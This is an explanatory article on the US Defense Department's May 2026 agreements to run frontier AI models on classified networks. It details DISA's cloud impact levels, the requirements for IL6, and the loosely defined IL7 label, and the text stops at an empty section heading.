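# Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks in the Pentagon's May 2026 AI agreements

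## What did the Pentagon announce in May 2026, and what is an impact level?

On 1 May 2026 the US Defense Department announced agreements with leading American technology companies to run their AI models on its classified networks, the closed networks where the armed forces store and exchange secret information. The agreements cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The department named two settings for them, Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7). An impact level is a grade for a cloud service, which is computing that a provider runs and customers use over a network. The grade depends on how sensitive the data is and how much harm its loss would do.

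The first release, that morning, listed seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Within hours, the office of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, announced in a post on X that Oracle had joined, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The department then amended the release on its website, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, to list eight companies, but some news reports from that day still list seven. President Donald Trump gave the Defense Department the name "War Department" by executive order in 2025, though an official change of name needs an act of Congress (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

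The department describes all eight as frontier AI companies, which is a loose use of the term. OpenAI and Google develop proprietary models, and Reflection, an NVIDIA-backed startup, makes open-source ones. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are on the list at least partly for their data centres. Michael told CNBC that the department had sought out open-source developers, proprietary model companies and "infrastructure companies like Microsoft and AWS" because "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

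That partner was Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and the most conspicuous company missing from the list. Claude was already in use on classified networks through software from the data company Palantir. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms prohibiting the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, and early in 2026 it designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Vincent reported that a federal district judge ruled in August that the designation was "illegal and baseless".

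The May release contains no prices, starting dates or model names. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract and that others were still settling the details. It is also unclear how far each company had got with its security approvals. Breaking Defense wrote that the eight companies' AIs "are now approved" for both levels, but the department said only that the companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" there. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* left open whether all eight had full authorization or whether some were on a faster path towards it, and the Pentagon did not answer the outlet's questions. The department's wording is safer to rely on, since an agreement to deploy a model is not yet permission to operate it. The department described the models' purpose only as serving "lawful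 operational use" and helping with "data synthesis", "situational understanding" and decision-making.

### GenAI.mil

The department's staff could already use commercial AI assistants for unclassified work, and the agreements extend this to classified work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own portal for these assistants, opened on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. The War Department (2025) announced at the launch that every tool on the portal was certified for IL5, the highest level for unclassified data. Users need a common access card, the military's electronic identity card, and must be on the department's unclassified network, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hanscom-based Cyber and Networks division key to AI innovation*. Gemini was the only assistant for the first months. OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok models were added on 31 August 2026, which gave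 users the chance of "a first, second and third opinion", as Lopez puts it in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

Use has grown quickly. In May the department reported that more than 1.3 million people had used the portal in its first five months, out of about three million eligible service members, civilian employees and contractors. In September Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in a single week. Neither number measures how much the tools helped people. The department said they have cut "many tasks from months to days" but gave no examples.

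Nobody may paste a secret document into GenAI.mil. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees how the government handles classified information, set out the general rule in a March 2026 notice. Government staff may not enter classified information into an AI system that is connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside their agency's control, or to any environment not accredited for such information (ISOO, 2026). Anyone who wants a model's help with classified material therefore has to use a model on a network already approved to hold that material.

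### Classified information and its networks

The United States classifies information at three levels, which President Barack Obama's Executive Order 13526 (2009) defines by the harm that disclosure could do. An official classifies information as confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security, as secret if the damage could be serious, and as top secret if it could be "exceptionally grave". The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level if there is significant doubt. The order is still in force, and ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) cites it as the source of the rules.

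A classification applies to information wherever it is copied or moved, so a person who summarises a secret report has to carry its markings over to the summary. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal a connection that none reveals alone.

Under the order, a person may read classified material only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know the information. The need to know depends on the person's current work, so a security clearance alone is not enough. For example, an analyst with a top secret clearance who follows one country's navy is not entitled to read top secret files about another country's missiles.

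The heads of a few departments, including the Secretary of Defense, may restrict particular information further by creating a special access programme when the threat to it is exceptional and the ordinary rules for its level would not protect it well enough. The order requires them to keep the number of people with access reasonably small. Intelligence agencies use a similar arrangement, called sensitive compartmented information (SCI), for their sources and methods. In both cases a person needs formal admission to the named programme or compartment, whatever their clearance. A compartment limits who can read information within a level, and is not a fourth level above top secret.

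The Pentagon keeps material of different levels on different networks, and two of these matter most here.

The Defense and State Departments use SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, to carry information classified up to secret. It runs on the same basic protocols as the internet and offers web pages and email, so the Nautilus Institute likens it and its top secret counterpart to a classified version of the civilian internet.

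That counterpart is JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, which carries top secret and compartmented information. It was designed for the intelligence agencies, but its role has since widened. According to the War Department's *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh*, by 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency was overhauling it to serve more of the defence community and other parts of government.

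Everyday unclassified business runs on a third network, NIPRNet, and this is the one from which staff reach GenAI.mil.

### Why the department grades cloud services

When a military organisation moves its files or software to a commercial cloud, it stores them on a company's machines, which may also hold other customers' data. Somebody has to judge whether the company's protections suit the military's data. If every unit did this separately, they would repeat the same inspection and might well reach different conclusions.

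The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's shared computing, deals with this through a common rulebook. The January 2025 edition is the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), or the cloud security guide for short. DISA assesses each service against the requirements for a given level and lists approved services in a catalogue. A military organisation works out how sensitive its data is, finds the matching level, and picks a service approved at that level. The organisation must still accept the remaining risk for its own mission.

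DISA defines the levels by both the sensitivity of the information and the harm that would follow if outsiders read it (a loss of confidentiality), someone altered it (a loss of integrity), or users could not get it when they needed it (a loss of availability). DISA checks availability only against a basic standard and leaves customers to write anything stricter into their contracts, so a high impact level does not guarantee that a service will keep running in a crisis.

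The guide has four levels.

| Level | Data the service may hold | How military users reach it |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information, and other unclassified information that needs little protection | The internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | NIPRNet, in most cases |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs stronger protection, and unclassified data from national security systems | NIPRNet, in most cases |
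| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | SIPRNet, or another approved circuit |

Controlled unclassified information is unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. Typical examples are health records, other personal data and export-controlled technical information. National security systems are government computer systems used for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons, and they can also hold unclassified data. DISA describes the likely harm from disclosure at both IL4 and IL5 as a "serious adverse effect". IL5 is for data that comes from a national security system or that needs more protection according to its owner, a law or a regulation.

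The numbering has gaps because an older scheme had six levels. In January 2015 DISA cut the six to four to make choosing among them simpler. DISA's *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2015) merged level 1, for public information, into level 2, and level 3, for the less sensitive controlled information, into level 4. The remaining levels kept their old numbers for consistency with earlier documents. The change was part of a wider loosening of the rules. Federal News Network reported that week that senior technology officials had admitted the department was slow to adopt cloud computing, mostly because of its own approval procedures, and that the new rules gave the technology chiefs of its component organisations more say over which risks to accept.

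The table has no IL7 because DISA's guide stops at secret. Breaking Defense calls IL7 "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems".

### Two common confusions

Classification applies to information, while an impact level applies to the cloud service that holds it. For example, a service needs approval at IL6 before anyone may store a secret document there. The executive order allows only three terms for classified information, and no impact level is among them. However, news coverage of the agreements often treated impact levels as a form of classification. DefenseScoop wrote of the department's "'Impact Level' classification system" and called IL7 "the most stringent security classification".

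Impact levels also do not correspond one-to-one with classification levels. Services at IL2, IL4 and IL5 hold no classified information, and IL6 covers both confidential and secret. This mismatch probably explains why Martin (2026) wrote in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that IL6 and IL7 networks handle information "up to the secret level". That is correct for IL6, but both Breaking Defense and DefenseScoop place IL7 higher, and a separate label would serve little purpose if IL7 had the same ceiling as IL6.

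The Pentagon's phrase "IL6 and IL7 network environments" blurs the difference between networks and cloud services. DISA assigns impact levels to cloud services, not networks, and users reach an IL6 service through a network called SIPRNet. The impact level also doesn't determine which information each user may read. If a model at IL6 can search a store of secret files, each user must still have a need to know whatever the model retrieves.

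Impact levels are also confused with FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, through which civilian agencies across the government approve commercial cloud services. DISA states that impact levels "are a DOD construct only" and that it is inaccurate to speak of a "FedRAMP Impact Level". FedRAMP's main security standards are called Low, Moderate and High, and the Pentagon builds on them. A service with FedRAMP approval at Moderate or above qualifies for IL2 more or less automatically. The assessment usually starts from the Moderate standard for IL4 and from High for IL5 and IL6, and the department then adds its own requirements. A company with FedRAMP High approval has therefore done only part of the work for IL5. Even more remains to be done for IL6, because the FedRAMP standards do not cover classified information.

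## What does Impact Level 6 require?

To reach IL6, a provider has to build a separate version of its cloud on hardware that only the government uses. It must house that hardware in a facility approved for classified work, connect it to SIPRNet instead of the internet, and use US citizens who have passed a background investigation to run it. It must also meet a long list of technical controls.

DISA sets these rules in the cloud security guide, whose version 1, release 2 is dated 30 January 2025. Some details may have changed, because DISA has since revised related documents. For example, the third release of its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2025) came out that August.

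### Why an IL6 service is not "commercially available"

The customers for an IL6 service are military organisations on SIPRNet, other federal agencies whose secret networks connect to it, and contractors that run a secret system for the department. The service may also hold sensitive unclassified data.

DISA writes that an IL6 service is not considered "commercially available", even though it expects the infrastructure to be "an exact or close copy" of what the company sells to other customers. Private customers cannot buy the service, even if they want the same level of isolation, because all of its infrastructure must be dedicated to government use and separate from the provider's other infrastructure. For the same reason, only a company under contract to the Defense Department or another federal agency may offer it.

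Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, divides its cloud into regions, which are groups of data centres. AWS lists its ordinary US East and US West regions as approved at IL2, its GovCloud regions at IL4 and IL5, and a separate Secret Region at IL6. A developer who knows the commercial cloud should find much of the Secret Region familiar, but AWS has to build, staff and maintain it separately.

Likewise, a company that offers an AI model may be able to bring that model to IL6 unchanged, but it cannot bring the commercial service through which the public uses the model.

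### Dedicated hardware

In an ordinary commercial cloud, several customers often share one physical server. Software called a hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Sharing makes cloud computing cheap, but a flaw in the hypervisor could let one customer reach another's data. DISA lists the provider's management systems and programming interfaces as other ways to reach that data. It also worries that if the police seize a company's data as evidence, they may take military data stored on the same disks.

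At IL6, DISA requires physical separation from every tenant outside the federal government, including state and local governments, companies and the public. This requirement also covers the networks and systems the provider uses to manage the hardware.

The rule is looser among federal tenants. Logical separation, meaning separation by software, is enough between the Defense Department and other federal agencies, and between one military organisation's systems and another's. For example, an Army logistics office and a Navy planning staff could use virtual machines on the same server. DISA does not give a reason for the difference, but if the software barrier between two military tenants failed, secret information would probably reach people who have a clearance but no need to know. That would be a less serious breach than exposing the information to a commercial customer.

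The specialised processors that run large AI models are expensive, and the rule lets several military organisations share one set. But those organisations then depend on software to keep their work apart.

### The building and its location

DISA requires a facility approved for processing classified information, with a rating at or above the highest classification of the data inside. On military property, this means a secure room approved for "open storage", where staff may keep classified material outside a safe. DISA requires this because anyone who can touch a server may be able to remove a disk or attach a device to it, which good network security does little to prevent.

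The facility does not have to be on a military base. DISA also recognises "virtually on-premises" infrastructure, which sits in a commercial data centre but which the department treats as inside its own perimeter. The provider must at least keep this equipment in a separate room, a cage or locked cabinets. An automated entry system must check a token or a biometric, such as a fingerprint, and record who enters and leaves. The building's owner must monitor the space with cameras and an intrusion alarm. Classified systems may need further protection.

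The rules also cover the reuse and disposal of storage devices. At IL5, a provider can reuse a device once it has thoroughly purged the military's data. At IL6, a provider working on military premises may not reuse a device at a lower classification level, so it cannot move old disks from the secret cloud into its commercial one. Before disposing of a device, the provider must sanitise it by the methods in a National Security Agency (NSA) manual.

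A foreign court or government could order a data centre on its territory to hand over the data it holds. DISA requires all data stored or processed for the department, at every impact level, to stay in places under exclusive US legal jurisdiction. The data must remain in the 50 states, the District of Columbia or outlying US areas unless it is on the department's own premises or the responsible official authorises another location. A US base abroad may qualify, depending on the agreement with the host country. The provider must also give its customer a list of every place where the data could be, and keep the list up to date.

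### A closed enclave

Separate servers offer limited protection if the provider controls them through the same systems as its other servers. Cloud companies run their data centres through a management plane, the systems that administrators use to install software, change settings and watch for faults. In a commercial cloud, the management plane may reach data centres around the world and connect to the company's corporate network, which connects to the internet. An attacker who took over the management plane could affect many customers without attacking any of them directly.

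DISA therefore treats an IL6 service as a secret enclave, a "closed self-contained environment" that contains only the service's processing, storage and management systems. The company's engineers may manage the service from another site, but only from a dedicated secret system. If the servers are on a military base and the engineers are not, the link between them must be an extension of SIPRNet or an encrypted connection that the department has approved.

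Machines in the enclave have separate SIPRNet addresses, and users find them through names ending in "smil.mil". The department's own servers on SIPRNet look up those names, without relying on the public internet's directory.

An IL6 enclave normally connects to SIPRNet, but DISA's guide also allows other approved circuits and mentions secret networks belonging to partner organisations. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes the enclave as "connected only to SIPRNet", apparently following an older edition of the guide. The guide's January 2025 list of separation rules omits those words.

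### Access over SIPRNet

An IL6 service connects to the rest of SIPRNet through a cloud access point, a group of devices that includes a firewall and an intrusion detector.

The access point's main purpose is to protect the military network from the cloud service. Under DISA's rules, the firewall lets through the service's replies to requests from the network. It blocks any other traffic from the cloud unless the department has authorised it to go to a particular destination. This makes it harder for an attacker who takes control of the service to explore SIPRNet from there.

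The same restriction would apply to an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software. An agent hosted in the cloud could answer a user's question, but it would probably need specific authorisation to open its own connection to a database elsewhere on SIPRNet. DISA also says the access point does not protect the application inside the cloud, which the customer or the provider has to protect separately.

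SIPRNet's isolation depends on encryption and controlled gateways as well as physical separation, because some of its traffic travels over lines the government does not own. When a service sits in a company's data centre, its traffic can travel partly over a commercial carrier's lines. Some authorised users, such as executives with special travel kits, reach SIPRNet across the internet. In both cases the traffic must use the Commercial National Security Algorithm suite, a set of encryption methods that the NSA has selected for national security systems. Internet traffic must also pass through approved gateways.

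### Encryption

The department also encrypts data after it arrives. At every impact level, DISA requires that the military be able to encrypt its stored data with keys that it alone controls. A provider's employee who copied a disk, or a hacker who broke into the storage system, could not read the data. The military can keep the keys on its own systems, in a dedicated hardware device that it manages, or in a key service that the NSA has evaluated. An NSA evaluation takes at least three months. After a data spill, the military can also make the stray data unreadable by deleting its key.

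Military administrators must encrypt the traffic they use to manage their systems at IL6, even inside SIPRNet. DISA gives need-to-know as the reason.

Software ordinarily has to decrypt data before working on it, so encrypting stored data does not protect a report while an AI model is summarising it. During that time, the text is in the server's memory in readable form, and its protection depends on the other rules, especially those on separation and staff.

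### The provider's staff

A provider's administrators normally lack permission to read a customer's data, but their work can give them the ability to. DISA therefore limits who may do these jobs. At IL6, anyone with access to the systems or information must be a US citizen. At IL5, access is also open to US nationals and "US persons", a legal category that includes permanent residents. An appendix to the guide gives this broader list for IL6 administrators too, but it refers readers to the section with the citizenship rule.

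The minimum background check is a Tier 3 investigation, which supports a secret clearance. People whose misconduct could do damage across the government or worldwide need a Tier 5 investigation, the kind used for top secret clearances. If a provider gives administrators only the access they need for a task, and only for as long as they need it, a subordinate administrator needs only Tier 3, but the supervising administrator must still have passed a Tier 5 investigation.

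The requirements reach well beyond the technical team:

- At least five of the provider's employees must have passed a Tier 5 investigation, so that they can attend higher-level meetings with the government.
- The company must have clearances for the people who will manage the service, including its top corporate management, or show that it can get them.
- Cleaners and maintenance workers who enter the server area need a Tier 3 investigation or an escort.
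- Staff must meet the department's own standards for training and certification in cybersecurity work. Commercial providers at IL5 and below are exempt from this.

Administrators and users log in with a physical token issued for secret systems, so someone who stole a password would still need the token.

These rules could be awkward for AI companies, which recruit many of their researchers from abroad. The people who know a model best may not be allowed to work on its classified copy. If that copy behaves strangely, cleared colleagues may have to solve the problem themselves or describe it to those experts without revealing classified information.

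### The control baseline

Besides these rules, a provider has to satisfy a baseline, which is a standard set of security controls. A control is a single safeguard, such as locking an account after repeated failed logins. Most of the controls come from a catalogue called SP 800-53, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The IL6 baseline has three layers:

1. **FedRAMP High.** This civilian standard is the starting point, as it is for IL5.
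2. **The national security controls of CNSSI 1253.** CNSSI 1253 is an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body. It adds controls that ordinary government systems do not need.
3. **The classified information overlay.** An overlay is a set of additions and changes for one kind of system. This one applies to systems that hold classified information. Where it conflicts with the values in the cloud security guide, the overlay takes precedence.

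DISA labels the result "HHx". The two Hs stand for high confidentiality and high integrity, and the x means the label does not set a level of availability. The military customer, rather than the provider, is responsible for some controls, such as managing its own user accounts.

The controls are specific. To limit password guessing, control AC-7 requires a system at IL5 to lock an administrator's account after three failed login attempts. Accounts that use a SIPRNet token get five attempts, presumably because a guesser would also need the token. Another administrator has to unlock the account. Control SC-18(4), which applies at IL5 and IL6, requires software to ask the user's permission before it runs code embedded in a document, such as a macro in a spreadsheet. Control SA-9(5) puts the rule on US jurisdiction into the checklist, so that an assessor can verify where the provider processes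 and stores data.

DISA also allows the department to carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in, on any provider's IL6 service at any time. It does not set out this power for the lower levels. The department must coordinate the tests with the provider, but the provider cannot choose the methods.

The first layer of the baseline is changing. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP has replaced Low, Moderate and High with four certification classes, and the former High is now class D. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, reports in *Time for a Change* that FedRAMP will stop taking applications under its existing "Rev5" process on 11 June 2027 and plans to end existing Rev5 authorisations by the end of 2028. DISA's January 2025 guide relies on the older terms and processes, so the agency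 will need to decide which of the new standards an IL6 assessment starts from.

### How IL6 differs from IL5

The commercial assistants on GenAI.mil already run at IL5, so what their makers still have to do is roughly to meet the requirements that IL6 adds.

| Requirement | IL5 | IL6 |
|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive data allowed | Unclassified | Secret |
| Control baseline | FedRAMP High and CNSSI 1253, with extra controls for national security systems | The same, including the extra controls, plus the classified information overlay |
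| Who may share the hardware | Federal government tenants | Federal government tenants |
| Building | Meets FedRAMP High's physical security rules and the department's additions | Approved for classified processing |
| Usual network | NIPRNet; the provider's network may also connect to the internet | SIPRNet or another approved circuit |
| Provider's management systems | May connect to the company's corporate network | Dedicated systems inside a secret enclave |
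| Citizenship of staff with access | US citizens, US nationals and US persons | US citizens only |
| Minimum investigation | Tier 2, or Tier 4 for access to customer data | Tier 3, or Tier 5 where the possible harm is government-wide or worldwide |
| How military users log in | Common access card | Token for secret systems |

IL5 and IL6 are most alike in their rules on shared hardware. Both require physical separation from tenants outside the federal government. However, DISA notes that the IL5 rule is under review, and another passage in the guide suggests that logical separation may be enough for unclassified services.

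IL5 and IL6 differ most in their connections. An IL5 service must be able to keep serving users on NIPRNet if the department cuts that network off from the internet, for example during a conflict. The rest of the time, the provider can manage and update the service through its normal systems. An IL6 provider must always work without those systems. A company that already runs an AI assistant at IL5 may therefore find it harder to add a second set of buildings, management tools and cleared staff than to meet the extra controls on the checklist.

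### What the rules leave unsaid about AI

DISA's guide does not mention artificial intelligence. An impact level covers only the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, and a model can perform badly without harming any of the three. For example, a model at IL6 might summarise ten secret reports for an analyst and include a ship movement that appears in none of them. The service would still meet its IL6 requirements, because the reports themselves would remain confidential, unchanged and available.

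Some of the existing rules may apply to models indirectly. A provider at IL4 or above must have a plan for keeping counterfeit parts and software with malicious code out of its supply chain. One could read this as covering a tampered model, but DISA does not mention a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or training data. The control on hidden programs covers code inside documents, but not ordinary sentences written to mislead a model that reads them.

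DISA sets citizenship, background investigation and training requirements for people with access to an IL6 system, but it has no equivalent for an AI agent that can open files and take actions there. DISA's guide also has no test of whether a model gives accurate answers, follows its instructions or indicates when it is unsure. The military organisation that wants to use the model has to judge those things itself before accepting the risk.

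## What is Impact Level 7, if the rulebook stops at 6?

Impact Level 7 (IL7) is a label for cloud services that hold information above secret. Defense Department officials use it in public, and the May 2026 release puts it beside IL6 as if the two had the same standing, but DISA's guide sets requirements for IL6 services and none for IL7. The rules for systems above secret are in other documents, which do not use DISA's numbering.

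### Where the public guide ends

DISA states this limit in the opening summary of its cloud security guide, which says that "missions above SECRET must follow existing applicable DOD policies". DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025), the companion guide for military organisations that use cloud services, has the same exclusion. So neither a company that wants to sell a top secret cloud service nor an office that wants to buy one can find the requirements in DISA's cloud rules.

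DISA says in a short note that the intelligence community, the group of US agencies that collect and analyse intelligence, offers approved cloud services above secret. For more information, it gives an email address for the cloud team of the department's chief information officer. The note does not name the services, their providers or the standard they had to meet.

DISA limits IL6 to information classified as secret or below "at this time", which leaves it room to raise the limit. It used the same phrase in the first edition ten years earlier.

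A company may have approval to handle top secret data without appearing at that level on the department's public list of approved services, so the list can mislead people who look for IL7 there. The list, Cyber Exchange's *Current Cloud Service Providers* (2025), has three entries for Amazon Web Services (AWS), at IL4, IL5 and IL6. None covers the top secret cloud services that AWS has a contract to supply to the department.

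### The section that DISA removed

DISA once drafted a section of its cloud security guide on services for information classified above secret. Section 3.2.7 was titled "Beyond Level 6: CSOs for Classified Information above SECRET". A CSO, or cloud service offering, is DISA's term for a single cloud service. The *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016) records that DISA removed the section from the edition of 18 March 2016 "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy".

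The previous final edition, DISA's *Department of Defense (DoD) Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide (SRG)*, came out in January 2015. Its list of levels ends with IL6, in section 3.2.6. The only sentence there about anything higher leaves more highly classified services, including those for compartmented information, to "other policies".

Section 3.2.7 was probably in the draft that DISA dated 23 June 2015 and released for public comment between the two editions. This is an inference, because the log lists dozens of changes in that draft but not a new section on higher classifications.

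The section probably did not set requirements for a seventh level. Inside Government Contracts' *DoD Issues Three Cloud Computing and Security Documents for Public Comment* (2015), a law firm's summary of the draft, says that the draft had four impact levels and that other policies would continue to govern information above secret, which was outside its scope. DISA's title for the section, "Beyond Level 6" rather than "Level 7", also suggests this.

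DISA did not explain what the confusion was. Perhaps it worried that companies would see a section on top secret services in a list of impact levels and assume that DISA approved those services through the same process. In such a section, DISA would also have been describing rules that other agencies write and can change.

The statement of scope in the final text, DISA's *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2016), places missions classified above secret under the policies of the department and the intelligence community. It also includes the note about the intelligence community's cloud services, which the January 2025 guide repeats almost word for word. The levels in DISA's *Cloud Computing SRG* (2018) also stop at 6.

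### How officials and reporters use the label

Some officials talk about IL7 as an ordinary part of the scale. At a Federal News Network event, Andrew Mapes, the department's acting principal deputy chief digital and AI officer, said that his office wanted to modernise GenAI.mil "not just at IL5, but IL6 and IL7", according to the outlet's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*. He did not explain the term, which suggests that people in his office use it routinely.

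Mapes also said that anybody with a common access card would be able to use the new capabilities. That cannot be true of the classified versions, because users of secret systems need a clearance and a different login token. He was probably describing the portal's users in general.

Reporters who covered the May agreements had to explain the label to their readers, and they explained it differently:

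| Outlet | What it takes IL7 to mean |
|---|---|
| Breaking Defense | A "semi-official term for the most highly classified systems" |
| DefenseScoop | The strictest tier, for "top secret, highly sensitive, or critical national security information" |
| Federal News Network | A level that "supports highly restricted data" |

None of the three outlets cites a document for its definition, and the definitions don't describe the same information. "Highly restricted" could apply to a secret file from a special access programme, which very few people may read even though it isn't among the most highly classified material. DefenseScoop's phrase, "critical national security information", is broader still. Some people would apply it to data from an unclassified weapons system, which DISA already covers under IL5.

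### What contracts and budgets call it

The department has bought cloud services above secret for years, and its paperwork usually names the classification instead of an impact level.

A December 2022 contract with AWS shows this most clearly. The contract is part of the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), through which the department's organisations order commercial cloud services from several providers. Washington Headquarters Services' *Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items* (2022) has a separate line for each kind of order:

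| Contract line | Impact levels named |
|---|---|
| Unclassified cloud | IL2, IL4 and IL5 |
| Secret cloud | IL6 |
| Top secret cloud | None |

The contract gives a number for every kind of order except the one in the last row. If IL7 had been the department's standard name for top secret cloud services in 2022, the drafters would probably have put it there. In a later JWCC document, the Department of Defense (2024) promises services "across all security domains, classification, and impact levels", treating classification and impact level as separate things.

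In another example, the Air Force asked for $27 million in the 2026 budget for a new programme that would supply commercial cloud infrastructure for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. HigherGov's *AF ISR Digital Infrastructure* describes the infrastructure by the data it would handle, sensitive compartmented information (SCI), rather than by an impact level.

The label does sometimes appear in procurement. *Top Secret (TS) Network Deployment and Security Accreditation Integration*, a subcontract notice on a website for government contractors, is for installing a "Knowledge Augmentation System" in a top secret network enclave "at Impact Level 7 (IL-7)". Another notice on the site, *Multi-Level Cloud Security Architecture & Cross Domain Solution (CDS) Maintenance*, covers work on a system that transfers data between networks of different classification. It lists the levels as "IL5,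 IL6, and TS/SCI/SAR", where the last item stands for top secret, SCI and "special access required". The website's descriptions are AI-generated summaries, so they are weak evidence of what the original notices contained. If they are accurate, some contractors use IL7 to mean top secret, while others don't use the term even where it would fit.

Most likely, people who work with IL2 to IL6 every day began using the next number as shorthand for whatever came above secret. The department then used this shorthand officially in its May release. It may also have a precise definition of Impact Level 7 in an unpublished document.

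### The rules for systems above secret

DISA's guide stops at secret, and no single rulebook covers information classified above that. The rules depend on whether the information is top secret with no further restriction, or belongs to an intelligence compartment or a special access programme.

Security for top secret information with no further restriction starts with the department's general process for managing security risk. DISA's 2016 guide quotes the instruction that sets out this process, DoD Instruction 8510.01, which applies to all department information technology that handles the department's information. An organisation works out how much harm a breach would do, chooses security controls to match, has the system assessed against them, and asks a responsible official to accept the remaining risk.

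SCI falls under the intelligence agencies' control system, and the Director of National Intelligence issues the directives for it. Two of those directives matter most for a cloud service.

Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503) covers how agencies approve information systems. It requires each agency to have an official who weighs the risk of running a system against the needs of the mission and decides whether that risk is acceptable. Under the directive, agencies should also accept one another's security evaluations where possible. A cloud provider that has passed one agency's assessment should not have to start again with the next, although the next agency still makes its own decision.

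Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) governs the rooms and buildings where people handle SCI. They may store, process, use or discuss it only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) that an authorised official has accredited. The accompanying standards cover matters such as wall and door construction, alarms, access control and soundproofing. If an AI model processes SCI, its servers and the analysts who type in questions and read the answers must all be in accredited facilities. An IL6 data centre, by contrast, needs approval for classified processing only up to secret.

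Special access programmes have their own guide, the Joint Special Access Program Implementation Guide (JSIG). It explains how the department's organisations and their contractors should apply the general risk process to systems that hold a programme's information. The general catalogue of controls leaves many settings open, such as how often administrators must review user accounts, and the JSIG specifies many of them. Officials responsible for these programmes decide whether to approve a system for them, so an intelligence agency's approval of the system for SCI is not enough.

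These rules have much in common with IL6 because ICD 503 and the JSIG both rely on the NIST control catalogue and the national security standards that DISA uses. A provider can therefore probably reuse much of its engineering and documentation. The bigger changes are in who gives approval, which clearances and programme access staff need, and where the equipment can go.

The networks may differ as well. JWICS carries top secret and compartmented intelligence, but it is not the only network above secret. A US Special Operations Command presentation, SOF Week's *Enterprise Information Systems* (2025), lists a data centre portfolio for "JWICS/SAPNET" alongside one for NIPRNet and SIPRNet. Judging by its name, SAPNET serves special access programmes. A model running on JWICS would not automatically be available on SAPNET.

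### Top secret cloud regions

A top secret cloud region serves the same purpose as the AWS Secret Region, but for top secret work, and it connects to top secret networks instead of SIPRNet.

The intelligence agencies bought this kind of service before DISA published its first cloud security guide. According to the CIA's *C2E CSP Statement of Work* (2020), a draft for a later cloud contract, the CIA awarded the Commercial Cloud Services (C2S) contract in 2013. Under it, a large commercial vendor supplied cloud computing to the whole intelligence community for information up to top secret and SCI. The agencies could also use IC-GovCloud. So in 2016 DISA could refer military organisations to existing top secret clouds without writing rules for new ones.

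The department has since gained its own contract for such services through JWCC. Under the AWS contract, organisations can order top secret services from a catalogue, including equipment for use in the field, and can order technical support, training and advice separately. They can also use the top secret lines for SCI and special access programmes at that classification. The contract has a ceiling of $9 billion across all levels, with no separate figure for top secret.

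Washington Headquarters Services, which awarded the contract, handed its administration to DISA in January 2023. DISA now manages a contract for top secret cloud services, which its own security guide excludes. This is not a conflict, because the contract sets out what an organisation may buy, while other rules determine what information the service may hold. However, the guide's January 2025 edition still refers readers only to the intelligence community's services, so it omits some of what the department can buy.

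### What an outsider can infer from "IL7"

IL7 in the May release most likely means a cloud environment approved for top secret information, since IL6 already covers ordinary secret data. That environment would have to be separate from the internet and from SIPRNet, which cannot carry top secret data.

It is less clear how much restricted information the label covers.

| Kind of information | Does "IL7" cover it? |
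|---|---|
| Top secret, no further restriction | Almost certainly |
| Top secret and in an SCI compartment | Probably |
| Top secret and in a special access programme | Unclear |
| Secret and in a special access programme | Unclear |

SCI is probably included because JWICS, the department's main top secret network, carries it. The department also says the agreements are meant to support intelligence work, and an environment that could not handle SCI would be little use to intelligence analysts. Even in an environment approved to hold SCI, the people who control a compartment can still keep its files from a model.

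The evidence is mixed on whether IL7 covers special access programmes. The AWS contract covers them in the same lines as other top secret work, which suggests that the department's buyers see them as one market. But they have their own security guide and, apparently, their own network, and each programme limits access to a short list of people, so a general-purpose AI service with many users would suit them poorly. The programmes might run separate copies of the same models, but the label doesn't show whether the department would call those copies IL7.

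The label also doesn't show who gave the approval. DISA approves services at IL6 against published requirements, so an outsider can see what a company had to do. At IL7, the decision might come from an intelligence agency, a military organisation or the officials in charge of a special access programme, and a company may need several such decisions. Anyone checking a company's claim that its model is "approved for IL7" would have to ask which organisation approved it, on which network and for what kinds of information.

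## How does a company get permission to run a model there?

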